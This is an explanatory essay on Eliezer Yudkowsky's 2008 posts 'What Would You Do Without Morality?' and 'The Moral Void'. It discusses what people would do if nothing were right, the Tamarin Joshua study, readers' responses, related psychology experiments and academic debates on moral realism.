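# Yudkowsky's "The Moral Void": what would you do if nothing were right?

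## What do the two posts ask?

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Moral Void*, a short essay, on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 June 2008. The day before, in *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, he had asked readers what they would do if someone proved to them that nothing is right. In the follow-up, he asks whether they would kill people if a true morality, one that doesn't depend on what anybody cares about, required them to.

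Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit then called the Singularity Institute. In 2008 he was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The two posts come early in a series of essays on the nature of morality. *Metaethics*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the essays, dates the series to between June and August 2008.

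Some philosophical terms help here, although Yudkowsky uses almost none of them in the two posts. Whether you ought to hand in a wallet you find on a bus is an ordinary ethical question. Metaethics is the study of what "ought" means in a claim like "you ought to hand it in", and what, if anything, makes such a claim true. A moral realist thinks that some of these claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so that keeping the wallet would be wrong even in a town where everybody keeps wallets and nobody minds. Some realists, the non-naturalists, add that moral facts have no causes or effects and that no experiment could find them. A moral nihilist thinks that nothing is right or wrong, including keeping the wallet or returning it. Academic philosophers mostly discuss nihilism in the form of error theory, which says that people who call something wrong are trying to state a fact, as people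 once did when they called a neighbour a witch, and that all such claims are false.

### A proof that nothing is right

Yudkowsky opens the first post with a joke. He once replied to people who say "Nothing is real" with, "That's great, but how does the nothing work?" The joke seems to hint at his method. Someone who says that nothing is real still has to account for tables and rain, and Yudkowsky wants someone who says that nothing is right to follow through in the same way.

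"The Moral Void" asks the reader to imagine learning, "suddenly and definitively", that nothing is moral and no act is forbidden. In this scenario, Yudkowsky has refuted whatever the reader takes morality to rest on and shown that nothing could replace it. He adds that he isn't telling anyone this in real life, so the post doesn't defend nihilism. He expects some readers to reply that their moral philosophy is as certain as 2 + 2 = 4, but he asks them to try anyway, even if the possibilities seem "logically incapable of any good reply".

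Yudkowsky then asks a series of questions, most of them about small things. Would you still tip cab drivers? Would you cheat on your partner? If a child had fainted on the train tracks, would you still drag the child off? You might switch to the cheapest food, since there is no reason you should have fun, or to very expensive food, since there is no reason you should save money for tomorrow. Neither choice follows, because if there is nothing you should do, then it isn't true that you should be thrifty or extravagant.

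Yudkowsky says you would have no reason to respond with despair either, by wearing black, writing gloomy poetry and calling altruists fools. He calls that response "just a cached thought", his phrase for an idea that people pull from memory without thinking it through. You might stay in bed instead, but eventually you would get hungry and stumble into the kitchen, and he asks what you would do after you had eaten.

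Yudkowsky also writes, "Suppose I proved that all utilities equaled zero," which makes the set-up ambiguous. A utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. If every outcome has the same number, the agent prefers none of them, and eating is no better than starving. That is a far bigger loss than the loss of right and wrong, since a person who stops believing in wrongness may still want to eat. One of the first commenters asked which of the two he meant. He seems to have meant the smaller loss, because the person in his story still gets hungry and goes to the kitchen. He never says so, though, and the post ends by repeating its main question without giving his own answer.

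### From a job interview to an off-switch

In *The Moral Void* Yudkowsky grants that there had been numerous objections from readers, "as well there should have been". He begins the new post with a different question, "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?", which he had once suggested as a "horrible" one to put to job candidates for a Friendly AI project. (Friendly AI was his name in the 2000s for a superintelligent AI that its makers build to have good effects.) A candidate who ticks "no" must say under what circumstances they would refuse to do the right thing. A candidate who ticks "yes" must say how inherently right it would have to be, and for how many babies. Both answers are uncomfortable, because "no" commits the candidate to something that outranks rightness and "yes" requires them to set a threshold for killing babies. One commenter complained that asking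 for a threshold assumes rightness comes in degrees, which a candidate might deny.

Yudkowsky next defends the previous day's question, arguing that it can benefit people other than nihilists. His example is a young man in Vichy France who can join the Resistance or stay at home to look after his mother, but can't do both. The case comes from a 1945 lecture by Jean-Paul Sartre, whom Yudkowsky doesn't name. Suppose someone says that both options are wrong and that the young man has had bad moral luck, meaning that he will deserve blame because of a situation he didn't choose. Yudkowsky grants this and asks, "when you cannot be innocent, justified, or praiseworthy, what will you choose anyway?" The young man still has to leave or stay. Even a convinced moral realist could end up in his position, with no right option in this one choice.

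Yudkowsky then notes that no reader said that, without morality, they would work out which behaviour maximises their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well their genes spread through their own children and their relatives') and do that. Yet some people think this is what morality adds up to. Yudkowsky thinks they misunderstand evolutionary psychology. He tests their view by asking why you would bother to spread your genes if doing so weren't moral, and whom it would help. Making all those egg or sperm donations wouldn't be much fun either. By contrast, you would probably drag the child off the tracks even with no justification at all.

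He applies the test to any philosophy that treats morality as "a great light in the sky", a phrase he adapts from the novelist Terry Pratchett, shining from outside people. For example, someone might believe that the meaning of life is to play non-zero-sum games, in which all the players can gain, because the universe has a built-in trend toward them. If that trend were no longer moral, it's hard to see why anyone would keep looking to it for guidance.

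The readers' silence is weak evidence for any of this. Commenters on Overcoming Bias were hardly representative of humanity, and Yudkowsky hadn't asked them about fitness. But the argument doesn't depend on the survey, because any reader can try the test themselves.

### Tamarin's schoolchildren

After considering that an external morality might fail to move people, Yudkowsky gives an example of people whom it moves too easily. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story of Jericho, in which Joshua's army kills the city's men, women, children and livestock. He asked them, "Do you think Joshua and the Israelites acted rightly or not?" By Yudkowsky's figures, 66% approved, 8% partially disapproved and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children got the same story with a "General Lin" and a Chinese kingdom of 3,000 years ago in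 place of Joshua and Israel, and 7% approved, 18% partially disapproved and 75% totally disapproved. Yudkowsky concludes that religious teaching gives children an off-switch for their morality, which anyone can flip by saying the word "God".

Accounts of the study give the same figures for General Lin but different ones for Joshua. *Joshua vs General Lin* (2006), a blog post that reproduces a summary of Tamarin's texts of 1966 and 1973, has the same 66%, 8% and 26%. But Mondoweiss' *A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015), a review based on Tamarin's 1973 book, reports 60% total approval of Joshua, 20% total disapproval and 20% in between. Vallely's newspaper column *Faith & Reason* (1997) also reports 60% approval. Perhaps the two sets of numbers come from different publications by Tamarin. The gap between Joshua and Lin is very large in both. Yudkowsky also describes the middle category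 slightly wrongly. Tamarin used it for "partial approval or disapproval", so some of those children partly approved.

He leaves out the more important fact that General Lin had a god too. In the story as Vallely quotes it, the Chinese War-God comes to Lin in a dream, promises him victory and orders him to kill every living soul in the cities, because the people there belong to other religions. If hearing that a god gave the order were enough to turn off a child's conscience, the children should have approved of Lin's killings too, but only about one in fourteen did. The difference between the groups was whose god gave the order and whose ancestors did the killing. Tamarin concluded that chauvinism influences moral judgment and that uncritical teaching of the Bible forms prejudices.

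Upbringing made a large difference among the children who read about Joshua. According to Mondoweiss, 95% of the boys at one religious school totally approved of the conquest, compared with about a third of the children in two groups from left-wing kibbutzim. That fits Yudkowsky's complaint about religious teaching, though it doesn't show that the word "God" alone changes children's judgments. Disapproval wasn't always humane. One girl objected to the conquest because she believed that Arabs are impure and that anyone who enters an impure land will share their curse.

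A commenter under *The Moral Void* doubted that the children had done anything unreasonable. Children don't understand many important things, the commenter argued, so it makes sense for them to trust authority figures much more than their own conclusions. The child who accepts a massacre because God ordered it follows the same policy as the child who looks both ways before crossing the road because Mum said so. The policy is generally good, but it fails here. This also accounts for the General Lin result, since hardly any child in Tel Aviv can have grown up with a Chinese war-god as an authority. If the commenter is right, "off-switch" is a harsh name for what happened. Yudkowsky's next step still works, because it requires only that most of the children endorsed a massacre because of something they had taken on trust about what is right.

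### What the tablet says

Yudkowsky asks whether you are sure you have no such switch yourself. The first adult he accuses is Leon Kass, of the US President's Council on Bioethics, who, according to Yudkowsky, is glad to see people die so long as it is "natural". This looks unfair. A commenter who found an interview with Kass reported that he was concerned about greatly extended lifespans, but could see both sides and opposed regulating research on ageing.

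The word "morality" is the less obvious candidate for an off-switch. Many people tell Yudkowsky that their favourite morality is part of the fabric of the universe. He pictures such a morality as a stone tablet in the nature of reality, in the structure of logic or "anywhere you care to put it". He then asks what you would do if you got to read the tablet and found "Pain Is Good" written on it.

Yudkowsky puts off the question of what you would do about it and asks what you would have wished the tablet to say. Would you want it to say that people should die of old age, or that they should live as long as they want? He then asks what you would write on the tablet yourself, and suggests that "maybe you should just do that."

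Anyone who can say what the best news would be already has a way of ranking possible inscriptions, and it can't have come from the tablet. They could also say roughly why they prefer one inscription to another. If the real inscription matches their ranking, they have learned little about what to do. If it clashes, and an external objective morality requires them to kill, Yudkowsky asks why they "should even listen". Several readers immediately replied that the purpose of a true morality would be to correct wishes like these.

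### A virtue without a name

Near the end, Yudkowsky praises the courage of a theist who defies what they believe to be the will of God, and accepts eternal damnation, to rescue a slave. He says a rationalist shouldn't aspire to be in that person's place, because the person must be badly mistaken about how the universe works, but he adds that "it warms my heart that humans are capable of it."

He links this to his earlier post "Something to Protect". He argued there that to become rational, you need a purpose that matters to you more than "rationality", or "the Way", as he calls the discipline. Otherwise you will choose "rationality" over success. In *The Moral Void* he says that this holds for morality as well.

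The void in the title "is a virtue which is nameless", not the abyss of meaninglessness, which Yudkowsky finds shallow. The line is hard to understand without his 2006 essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", which names eleven virtues, such as curiosity and lightness, and leaves the twelfth nameless. When he lists them all at the end, he calls the twelfth "the void". To explain it he quotes Miyamoto Musashi, the seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman whose *Book of Five Rings* closes with a "Book of the Void". Musashi advises that a swordsman must intend every parry and strike to cut the enemy, because if he thinks only about parrying he will never manage the cut. Yudkowsky compares the cut to reaching the correct answer, and says that having reasoned with propriety is no excuse for missing it. Applied to ethics, the idea seems to be that the point of a moral theory is something like getting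 the child off the tracks, and that a person who obeys the theory while the train comes has missed that point.

The text has changed a little since 2008. Early commenters quote the line about not listening with "kill babies" where it now has "kill people", so Yudkowsky evidently revised it. The interview question still mentions babies. He also says in the comments that he edited the post after a reader objected to a potshot at Nietzsche. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book of his essays, appears to omit the second post. In the web edition, "Changing Your Metaethics", which he wrote a month later, follows *What Would You Do Without Morality?* Someone who knows only the book would have read about the proof that nothing is right but not about the tablet.

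They would be missing a separate problem. If you would drag the child off the tracks even after a proof of nihilism, you have learned that compassion or habit is enough to motivate you, without any "should". The proof gives you no reason against the rescue, but the tablet does. If its inscription is true and forbids the rescue, then whoever saves the child does wrong and knows it. You could be quite sure what you would do in the first case and have no idea about the second. The tablet poses no problem for a nihilist, who thinks no such tablet exists. A realist may find the proof of nihilism as unthinkable as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, but would still have to say what they would do if the true morality were monstrous, or explain why it couldn't be.

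## Would you act differently if nothing were right?

It depends on what the proof takes away, and the first commenter on *What Would You Do Without Morality?* considered three cases. If Yudkowsky had shown only that nothing is morally right, the commenter would do less for "abstract goods" but would still act on desires and on whatever was happening at the time. If he had shown that nothing has any value, the commenter expected those desires to restore the belief in value over time. If the proof also removed the desires, the commenter would no longer do anything deliberately.

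Another commenter imagined a machine in this last condition. It has a finite list of possible actions and a utility for each, and it does whatever has the highest utility. One day all the utilities become equal, so the machine picks one action at random, then another, and the result is twitching and gibberish that look like a seizure. The commenter wrote that such a machine would never be more intelligent than a jellyfish. A reader called James Andrix objected that picking at random is also a choice that needs a reason, and that doing nothing is no better, since setting every motor to 0 is as much a choice as setting every motor to 1. The commenter who imagined the machine agreed that it was choosing, but said that the outcome of a tie depends on how someone happened to write the program.

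That makes the equal-utility question useless for Yudkowsky's purpose. The machine no longer has any preferences, so its behavior reveals only its tie-breaking rule. The question is interesting only if the desires remain.

One commenter argued that even the equal-utility proof should not change what you do unless you are completely certain of it. Suppose you are 99% sure that all utilities are zero, and 1% sure that your old ones were correct and assigned 100 to saving the child on the tracks and 0 to walking past. The expected utility of saving the child is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, and that of walking past is 0. Saving the child still has the higher expected utility, and any other act that was best before is still best, because the hypothesis that nothing has value adds zero to every option. The commenter conceded that the argument fails at 100% certainty, which is what Yudkowsky asks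 us to imagine. The argument also assumes that you would still choose by expected utility after hearing the proof.

### What readers said they would do

Most commenters answered that nothing would change. One had tried living "without meaning" for a week and noticed little difference. Another reader suspected that these people were telling the truth, but mainly because they already thought moral claims were false or meaningless. If so, their answers are evidence that people who reject moral claims can lead ordinary lives, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone who believes in morality stops believing in it.

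A few commenters described losing the belief that anything is right, or seeing someone else lose it. One gave up moral realism after reading Joshua Greene and Richard Joyce, two academic critics of it. He needed about a year to get over it and ended up a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. Another had a crisis at 15. He wore black, stayed in bed, and stared at the wall after getting up to eat, but eventually settled on doing whatever felt best. A third reported persuading a Catholic schoolmate that nothing is right, and said the schoolmate attempted suicide the same day. The schoolmate also had a crush on the commenter, so the argument may not have been the only cause. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that losing this belief can be very hard on someone even if they later live much as before.

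Other readers expected to do less for causes they supported on principle. One would give up veganism, Fairtrade and large donations to charity, and might punch strangers for fun if he was sure he'd never meet them again. But a reader who had been vegetarian for fifteen years no longer believed it was "wrong" to cause animals unnecessary suffering, and still didn't eat them. Another would pull the child off the tracks out of instinct. Perhaps moral belief affects behaviour more when the beneficiaries are far away and no strong feeling prompts you to help, though habit can evidently replace it in those cases too.

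Some commenters predicted paralysis. One reasoned that with no logical basis for any action, he would have to do nothing and would die within days, but he added that he would never really do this. Someone replied that in that case he wasn't answering the question. In a later exchange, a reader said they would sit still until hunger overrode their thinking, eat, and sit down again. Asked whether it wouldn't be easier to follow their other impulses too, they replied, "Perhaps, but why should I do what's easier?" But they had no reason to sit still either, since inactivity needs a justification too, as does setting the motors to 0 in Andrix's example.

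At least two people would have tried to keep the proof secret. The first thought it would devastate many people, and the second relied on everyone else continuing to behave altruistically. Neither needed morality as a reason, since compassion was enough for the first and prudence for the second.

In notes on *What Would You Do Without Morality?* on LessWrong's old wiki, a reader complains that the answer depends on how Yudkowsky refuted your moral philosophy, which he doesn't specify. For example, one commenter under the post said his morality was an urge to care for others and a system for doing it well. If someone proved that charity makes the poor dependent, he would change the system and help in some other way. The urge couldn't be refuted, he said, because urges aren't true or false. He would probably become selfish only if someone proved that other people have no inner experience.

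### Can people predict this about themselves?

A commenter called Dynamically Linked didn't believe the reassuring answers. He argued that most moral philosophies forbid cheating, stealing and murder, so there would surely be more of all three if everyone became convinced that these philosophies were false. He thought nobody would admit under their real name to planning any, because people want to believe, and want others to believe, that they are naturally good. One reader replied that he was using his real name and did expect to do things he currently considered immoral. Much later, another wrote that without morality only the fear of punishment would keep him from committing rape. So some people do admit to such things, but we can't tell from a comment thread how many others kept quiet. Another reader questioned whether people refrain from murder because a philosophy tells them to.

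The commenter Unknown asked everyone who had answered "no change" whether they would behave differently with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd uses it to seduce the queen and seize the throne. Several said of course they would, just as they would with a billion dollars. One would bug the Oval Office to expose the Bush administration. Another expected to do some perverted things and feel guilty about them, and didn't think this was the same as a world without morality.

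Plato's ring of Gyges makes its wearer invisible, so a thief wouldn't get caught, but stealing would still be wrong. Under Yudkowsky's hypothetical proof that nothing is right or wrong, stealing would no longer be wrong, but a thief could still get caught. Someone who would steal only with the ring is honest out of fear, and the proof gives them no new reason to steal. Someone who wouldn't steal even with the ring might be held back by a belief that theft is wrong or by sympathy for the victim. To find out which, you would have to give them both the ring and the proof.

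Pablo Stafforini, another commenter, objected to the readers who said they would simply look after themselves. He argued that nearly every reason to doubt morality is also a reason to doubt practical rationality, the idea that there are things you ought to do for your own good. Someone who asks why they should care about other people can also ask why they should care about themselves in thirty years. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it would be rational to be selfish if there were no morality. But it doesn't apply to the many commenters who said only that they would do what they wanted, because they didn't claim that they ought to.

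### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tested whether nudging people's views about morality changes what they do. Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, had a street canvasser near Boston subway stations ask 138 passers-by to donate to a charity for poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever in the world you come from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, "so there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". The other 47 heard neither question. People who heard the first question were twice as likely to donate as people in either other group.

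In a second experiment, 191 people online said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The averages were $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after a reworded anti-realist one and $6.17 after a neutral question about online studies.

For Yudkowsky's question, the important comparison is between the anti-realist and neutral groups, which didn't differ significantly in generosity in either experiment. Only the reminder of realism seemed to have an effect, making people more generous. With about fifty people in each group, though, the experiments could easily have missed a modest drop in generosity after the anti-realist reminder.

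In 2013, Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported worse conduct after relativist prompts. According to the summary in Pölzler and Wright's *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (2019), people primed with subjectivism were more likely than people primed with objectivism to cheat in a lottery or say they would be willing to steal. Zhang, Tong and Peng adapted part of this work for 150 people in China in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?* (2024). Participants read a short text about marriage customs that presented morality as absolute, as a product of culture or as a tool societies develop to solve their problems. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy a product mistakenly priced very low at an automated checkout. The averages were 2.54 for the absolutist text, 3.38 for the relativist one and 2.48 for the problem-solving one.

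All three groups' averages were on the honest side of the scale, and the purchase was imaginary. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the relativist text lowered people's standards or the other two texts raised them. The problem-solving text is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's question because its readers were also told that morality has no fixed, universal answers, yet they were no more tempted than those who read the absolutist text. If the result holds up, people's behavior may depend more on what replaces their belief in an absolute morality than on losing that belief.

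Young and Durwin's result may not hold up. They cite as a precedent a 2008 study in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants couldn't reproduce that effect. It is somewhat reassuring that Young and Durwin got the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis, but they ran that check themselves.

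Even if the effects are real, hearing a leading question from a stranger is very different from being shown a proof of nihilism. All but one of the passers-by agreed with whichever statement they heard, so the question probably drew attention to something they already half believed. Relativism also isn't nihilism, because a relativist can still think that stealing is wrong in Boston. And people might act quite differently after living with a conclusion for a year. Pölzler and Wright also doubt that most studies in this field measure beliefs about objective morality. In one of their own studies, which tried to avoid the usual faults, at least 87% of responses favoured some alternative to objectivism. If that is roughly right, many people already live without believing in objective morality and behave no worse than other people.

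### Would it be a betrayal?

In *Immoral realism*, the philosopher Max Khan Hayward (2019) asks what it would be decent to do if we learned that there are no moral facts of the kind non-naturalists believe in. He thinks that anyone who would then stop caring about other people has a moral fault, and that non-naturalism implies that they should stop.

He starts from the fact that we judge people partly by what would make them drop their commitments. You might reasonably owe your partner less after discovering that she has been cheating on you for five years. But if you would stop caring about her because she put on weight, you are "a nasty brute", even if she never does. Hayward then compares three conditional claims:

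- A fan of the New York Mets says that if they lose tonight, nothing matters.
- Ivan, in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, says that if God is dead, everything is permitted.
- Derek Parfit, the best-known recent defender of non-naturalism, says that if there are no non-natural moral truths, nothing matters.

Nobody means the first one seriously, and it would be contemptible if they did. Hayward thinks the other two are contemptible for the same reason. Non-natural facts have no effects, so if there were none, your partner's pain, your years together and the promises you made her would all be the same. Abandoning her over such a discovery would be as deep a betrayal as abandoning her over a baseball result. But Hayward accepts that some discoveries should end our concern for others, such as learning that there is no external world and that we imagined everyone we know. His view is close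 to that of the commenter who would turn selfish only if other people had no inner experience, since both make concern for people depend on facts about those people.

Hayward also has an answer to the commenters who would carry on as before. He says a nihilist might still treat her partner well, but she has lost at least one of her motives for doing so, the judgment that her partner matters, and her partner could fairly complain about that. The commenters could reply that someone who never relied on that judgment loses nothing by giving it up.

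Non-naturalists can object that basic moral truths hold necessarily, like those of mathematics, so the situation Parfit describes could never arise. Hayward replies that we judge people's attitudes to impossible situations too, and that anyone prepared to torture a unicorn has something wrong with them. More importantly, philosophers do change their minds about non-naturalism, so they can sensibly ask now what they would do about their partners if they changed their own minds.

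David Enoch, a leading non-naturalist, seems to me to have the stronger argument here. He accepts the conditional "if there are no non-natural properties, then no action is wrong", but denies that a realist who came to believe the first half would have to conclude the second. He compares it to "if I have no brain, I have no thoughts". You probably believe this because you believe that no creature can think without a brain. If a surgeon opened your skull and found it empty, you would conclude that a creature can think without a brain, and drop the conditional rather than conclude that you have no thoughts. Philosophers call such a conditional "junk knowledge", because you can know it but can't use it to learn anything further. Similarly, a realist who became convinced that there are no non-natural facts could decide that wrongness never needed them, and go on believing that cruelty is wrong.

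The parallel works only if the realist is surer that cruelty is wrong than that wrongness needs non-natural facts, as many realists surely are. But Hayward can then ask why they posited those facts at all, if morality could manage without them. He asks this about David Lewis's similar suggestion that disappointed non-naturalists could adopt some other account of morality as a "second best". In a later paper, *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm*, Matthew Bedke presses the point as a dilemma: it is immoral for non-naturalists to let their moral views depend on a non-natural realm, and irrational for them not to. The empty skull example shows that dropping the conditional isn't always irrational, but not that non-naturalism was worth believing in the first place.

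Camil Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, argues that a more modest realism escapes the objection. Minimal realists treat "cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks" as a moral claim, meaning roughly that cruelty would still be wrong if we all came to approve of it. They don't base this claim on a further layer of reality, so no discovery about such a layer could threaten their concern for anyone. Hayward doubts that this position is coherent. He argues that if moral truth is really independent of what we think, minimal realists must also admit that they could be right about every natural fact and still wrong about whether their partners matter.

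Yudkowsky's thought experiment is harsher than Hayward's. He imagines having shown "that nothing could fill its place", which rules out both Enoch's way of keeping the moral belief and Lewis's second best. Anyone who accepts the proof has only their desires and habits to guide them.

### What to do with the word "wrong"

Error theorists already believe that nothing is right, and they disagree about what to do with moral language. Abolitionists such as Richard Garner would get rid of it, as we got rid of talk about witches, partly because they think it makes conflicts more bitter. Joyce would keep it as a useful fiction. On his view, you don't believe that stealing is wrong, but you let yourself think of it as wrong because this helps you resist temptations you would later regret giving in to. Jonas Olson recommends that people keep their moral beliefs in daily life and attend to the error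 theory only when doing philosophy.

They are all recommending what would serve the aims we already have, such as living peacefully with other people, since none of them can mean that we morally ought to follow their advice. Stafforini's objection therefore applies to them too. If the arguments against morality also show that nobody has reason to pursue their own aims, error theorists can tell us what would happen if we gave up the word "wrong" but not whether we should.

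## If morality demanded atrocities, should you obey?

Yudkowsky makes his case in *The Moral Void* almost entirely through questions, so any list of premises is a reconstruction. This one seems close to what he had in mind:

1. If there is a morality that doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, you could find out that it requires something horrible, such as killing babies.
2. You already know what you would want it to require, and you didn't need to read the tablet to know that.
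3. If it required you to kill babies, your only reason to obey would be that it is the true morality.
4. That isn't a good enough reason.
5. So you should do what you would have wanted the tablet to require, whatever the inscription is.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, because you might have no reason to obey the tablet and no reason to follow your own wishes either. Yudkowsky only suggests the step from rejecting the tablet to following your wishes, and most of his critics attacked earlier steps.

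One commenter recognised half of the Euthyphro dilemma, from a dialogue by Plato: is an act right because God commands it, or does God command it because it is right? If God's command makes acts right, then killing a baby would be right if he commanded it. If he commands acts because they are right, he follows a standard that he didn't make. The second answer protects believers from a cruel God, but Yudkowsky asks what they would do if the standard itself were cruel. That is harder to answer because the tablet states what is right, so its reader can't treat that as an open question, as someone who hears a terrible command from God still can.

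### Is "why should you listen?" a real question?

Several readers objected to the question. They argued that if morality requires you to kill babies, then you should kill babies, so Yudkowsky is asking why you should do what you should do. One compared this to asking, "if 2 and 2 make 5, why should I admit it?" This reader didn't believe that 2 and 2 make 5, or that anyone should kill babies, but would have to accept either claim if it turned out to be true. In this reader's view, anyone who refused would be rejecting an argument just because they disliked its conclusion. Another reader would treat "pain is bad" as one more mistaken intuition, and pointed out that a psychopath could also write a tablet to suit himself.

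David Enoch, the non-naturalist who gave the empty skull example, also has a mathematical example that supports these readers. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose every mathematician agreed that the proof had a flaw and that a computer had found a counterexample. Enoch says you would stop believing the theorem, however sure of it you are now. Perhaps a reasonable person should be just as willing to change their mind about killing.

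But in the arithmetic case you only have to change a belief. You could believe that the tablet is the true morality and still refuse to hurt anyone. One commenter disagreed, saying that anyone who refused would show they hadn't really accepted the tablet. So the disagreement is partly about whether you can sincerely conclude that you ought to do something and still have to decide whether to do it.

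### Could morality turn out to be monstrous?

Another commenter thought the supposition was meaningless. If the structure of the universe is something mathematical, like the prime number theorem, then supposing it is different leads to a contradiction, and you can prove anything from a contradiction. For realists who think basic moral truths are necessary too, "what if morality required killing babies?" might be as meaningless as "what if 7 weren't prime?"

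Enoch's example suggests this reasoning is too hasty. If Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it couldn't have been false, but most people haven't checked the proof and can sensibly say what they would think if the proof failed. Yudkowsky likewise asks what you would do if the tablet *turned out* to read "Pain Is Good". You can ask this kind of question about any truth you might be mistaken about, and you can hope for a particular answer, as mathematicians hope that a conjecture is true.

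Still, you could check a counterexample to Fermat by multiplying it out. It's hard to think of a similar way to check that killing babies is right, and if an inscription said so, you would have more reason to doubt the inscription than to believe it. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky's own reply to the question of how he would explain waking up with a blue tentacle for an arm. He wouldn't explain it, because "It isn't going to happen." A realist can say the same about a tablet that shows killing babies is right. That is a good reason not to worry about such a tablet, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question.

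### A tablet without reasons

A later commenter objected that the tablet states moral truths without explaining them, and that a tablet of surprising theorems without proofs would be just as puzzling. Mathematicians accept the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can split a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, because they can follow the proof. If morality works like mathematics, a shocking moral truth would come with an argument too. On this view, Yudkowsky has found a problem with unexplained commands but not with objective morality.

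This seems right, but the tablet lacks a good track record as well as an explanation. If a tablet of theorems had been correct every time anyone checked, mathematicians would probably believe the rest of it without proofs. A moral tablet that starts with "Pain Is Good" gives us reason to distrust the rest. If Yudkowsky added an argument to the tablet, you would have to decide whether you were surer of every premise than you were that killing babies is wrong. Another commenter doubted that there could be such an argument, arguing that you can't derive a "should" from the laws of physics. The first commenter replied that we do work out how we should build bridges. But that "should" depends on wanting the bridge to stay up, and the tablet's morality isn't meant to depend on what anyone wants.

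Some academic philosophers have discussed a version of the tablet that answers every moral question. Melis Erdur, a critic of moral realism, imagined that the moral truth arrived in our minds whenever we formed a moral question. She argued that realists would have to welcome this, although it would let people stop thinking about their lives and the people in them. In *On the Alleged Laziness of Moral Realists*, Weltman calls the arrangement a telegraph from the moral realm and replies that realists don't have to act on its answers alone, because one of the objective moral truths might be that you mustn't act without reflecting. Suppose you ask whether to lie to your friend Val, intending to follow whatever answer you receive. The answer should be that both options are wrong, since either way you would be acting without having thought about honesty or loyalty.

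So a realist can read "kill" on the tablet and decline to act on that alone. But Weltman's realist declines because of another moral truth, that people ought to reflect. This defence would fail if "don't reflect" were also written on the tablet. Even without that instruction, Weltman allows that it may be fine to follow the telegraph once you have reflected enough. Yudkowsky would then ask about someone who has reflected carefully and still gets the answer "kill".

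### Ought and ought-twin

The best academic support for asking "why should you even listen?" comes from Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher who is willing to grant moral realism. His *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) responds to a book in which Timothy Williamson argues that we know many moral truths and that they don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane mostly agrees, but he doesn't think that knowing what you ought to do settles what to do.

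He imagines two communities, each facing a choice between killing one person to save five and letting the five die. In the first community, the word "ought" refers to a property that killing the one has, while the matching word in the second refers to a rival property, ought-twin, that sparing the one has. Both communities could know every fact about both properties, be mistaken about nothing, and still do opposite things.

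Now suppose you know all these facts too. You ought to kill the one, and you ought-twin not to. Adding that you ought to do what you ought to do doesn't help, because you also ought-twin to do what you ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane stipulates that you really ought to kill the one, in whatever sense of "ought" you like, and he thinks you still have to decide what to do. He calls this a "new open question". The old one, which he traces to Hume and G. E. Moore, is whether something is good, which you can still ask when you know every descriptive fact about it.

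He considers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

- You can know that you ought to do something without feeling any motivation to do it. Clarke-Doane says this misses the point, because he is asking what to decide and not what would motivate you.
- "Ought" might pick out a more natural property than "ought-twin", as "green" is more natural than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards". If naturalness is just a descriptive feature, he doesn't see why it should matter. One community's word "tasty" might pick out a very natural property because all the food it likes contains the same chemical element, but that wouldn't give it better taste. If naturalness does carry moral weight, then there is also a natural-twin, and you have to choose between those.
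- There might be no such property as ought-twin. He replies that you would still have to decide whether to go by the one property that exists.
- Knowing what you ought to do might simply *be* settling what to do. If this "settling" is another fact, it has a twin as well. If it is a commitment or an intention, then you closed the question by committing yourself, and the knowledge alone didn't do it.

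Realists will probably like the last reply best. People don't normally conclude that they ought to do something and then wonder which kind of ought to follow, and ought-twin can sound like a name for what some other community favours. But realists would need to explain why "I ought to" settles what to do when "I ought-twin to" doesn't, and Clarke-Doane has a reply to any further fact they cite. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they don't treat "I ought to kill the one" as a report of a fact. On their view, judging that you ought to do it is already deciding to do it.

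If Clarke-Doane is right, Yudkowsky's question makes sense even when you ask it about a true morality. But this doesn't support the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, from refusing the tablet to doing what you would have written on it. If no fact settles what to do, then facts about your own wishes don't either. Joe Carlsmith makes this point in a footnote to *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023). Some anti-realists think you should do whatever you would want in certain ideal circumstances. Carlsmith replies that "you've still got to decide" even if you learn that you would want to kill babies in those circumstances.

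### Could evidence make you doubt that torture is bad?

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that non-naturalists like him mostly don't follow anything like a tablet. He argues in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* that your reason to help a child in pain is the pain. The non-natural property of badness only marks pain as something to prevent, and caring about the mark instead of the child would be a kind of fetishism. He allows for exceptions, such as when you know everything about chicken psychology but still don't know whether killing a happy chicken painlessly is wrong. It would be reasonable to want the moral answer, and presumably to read a tablet that had it.

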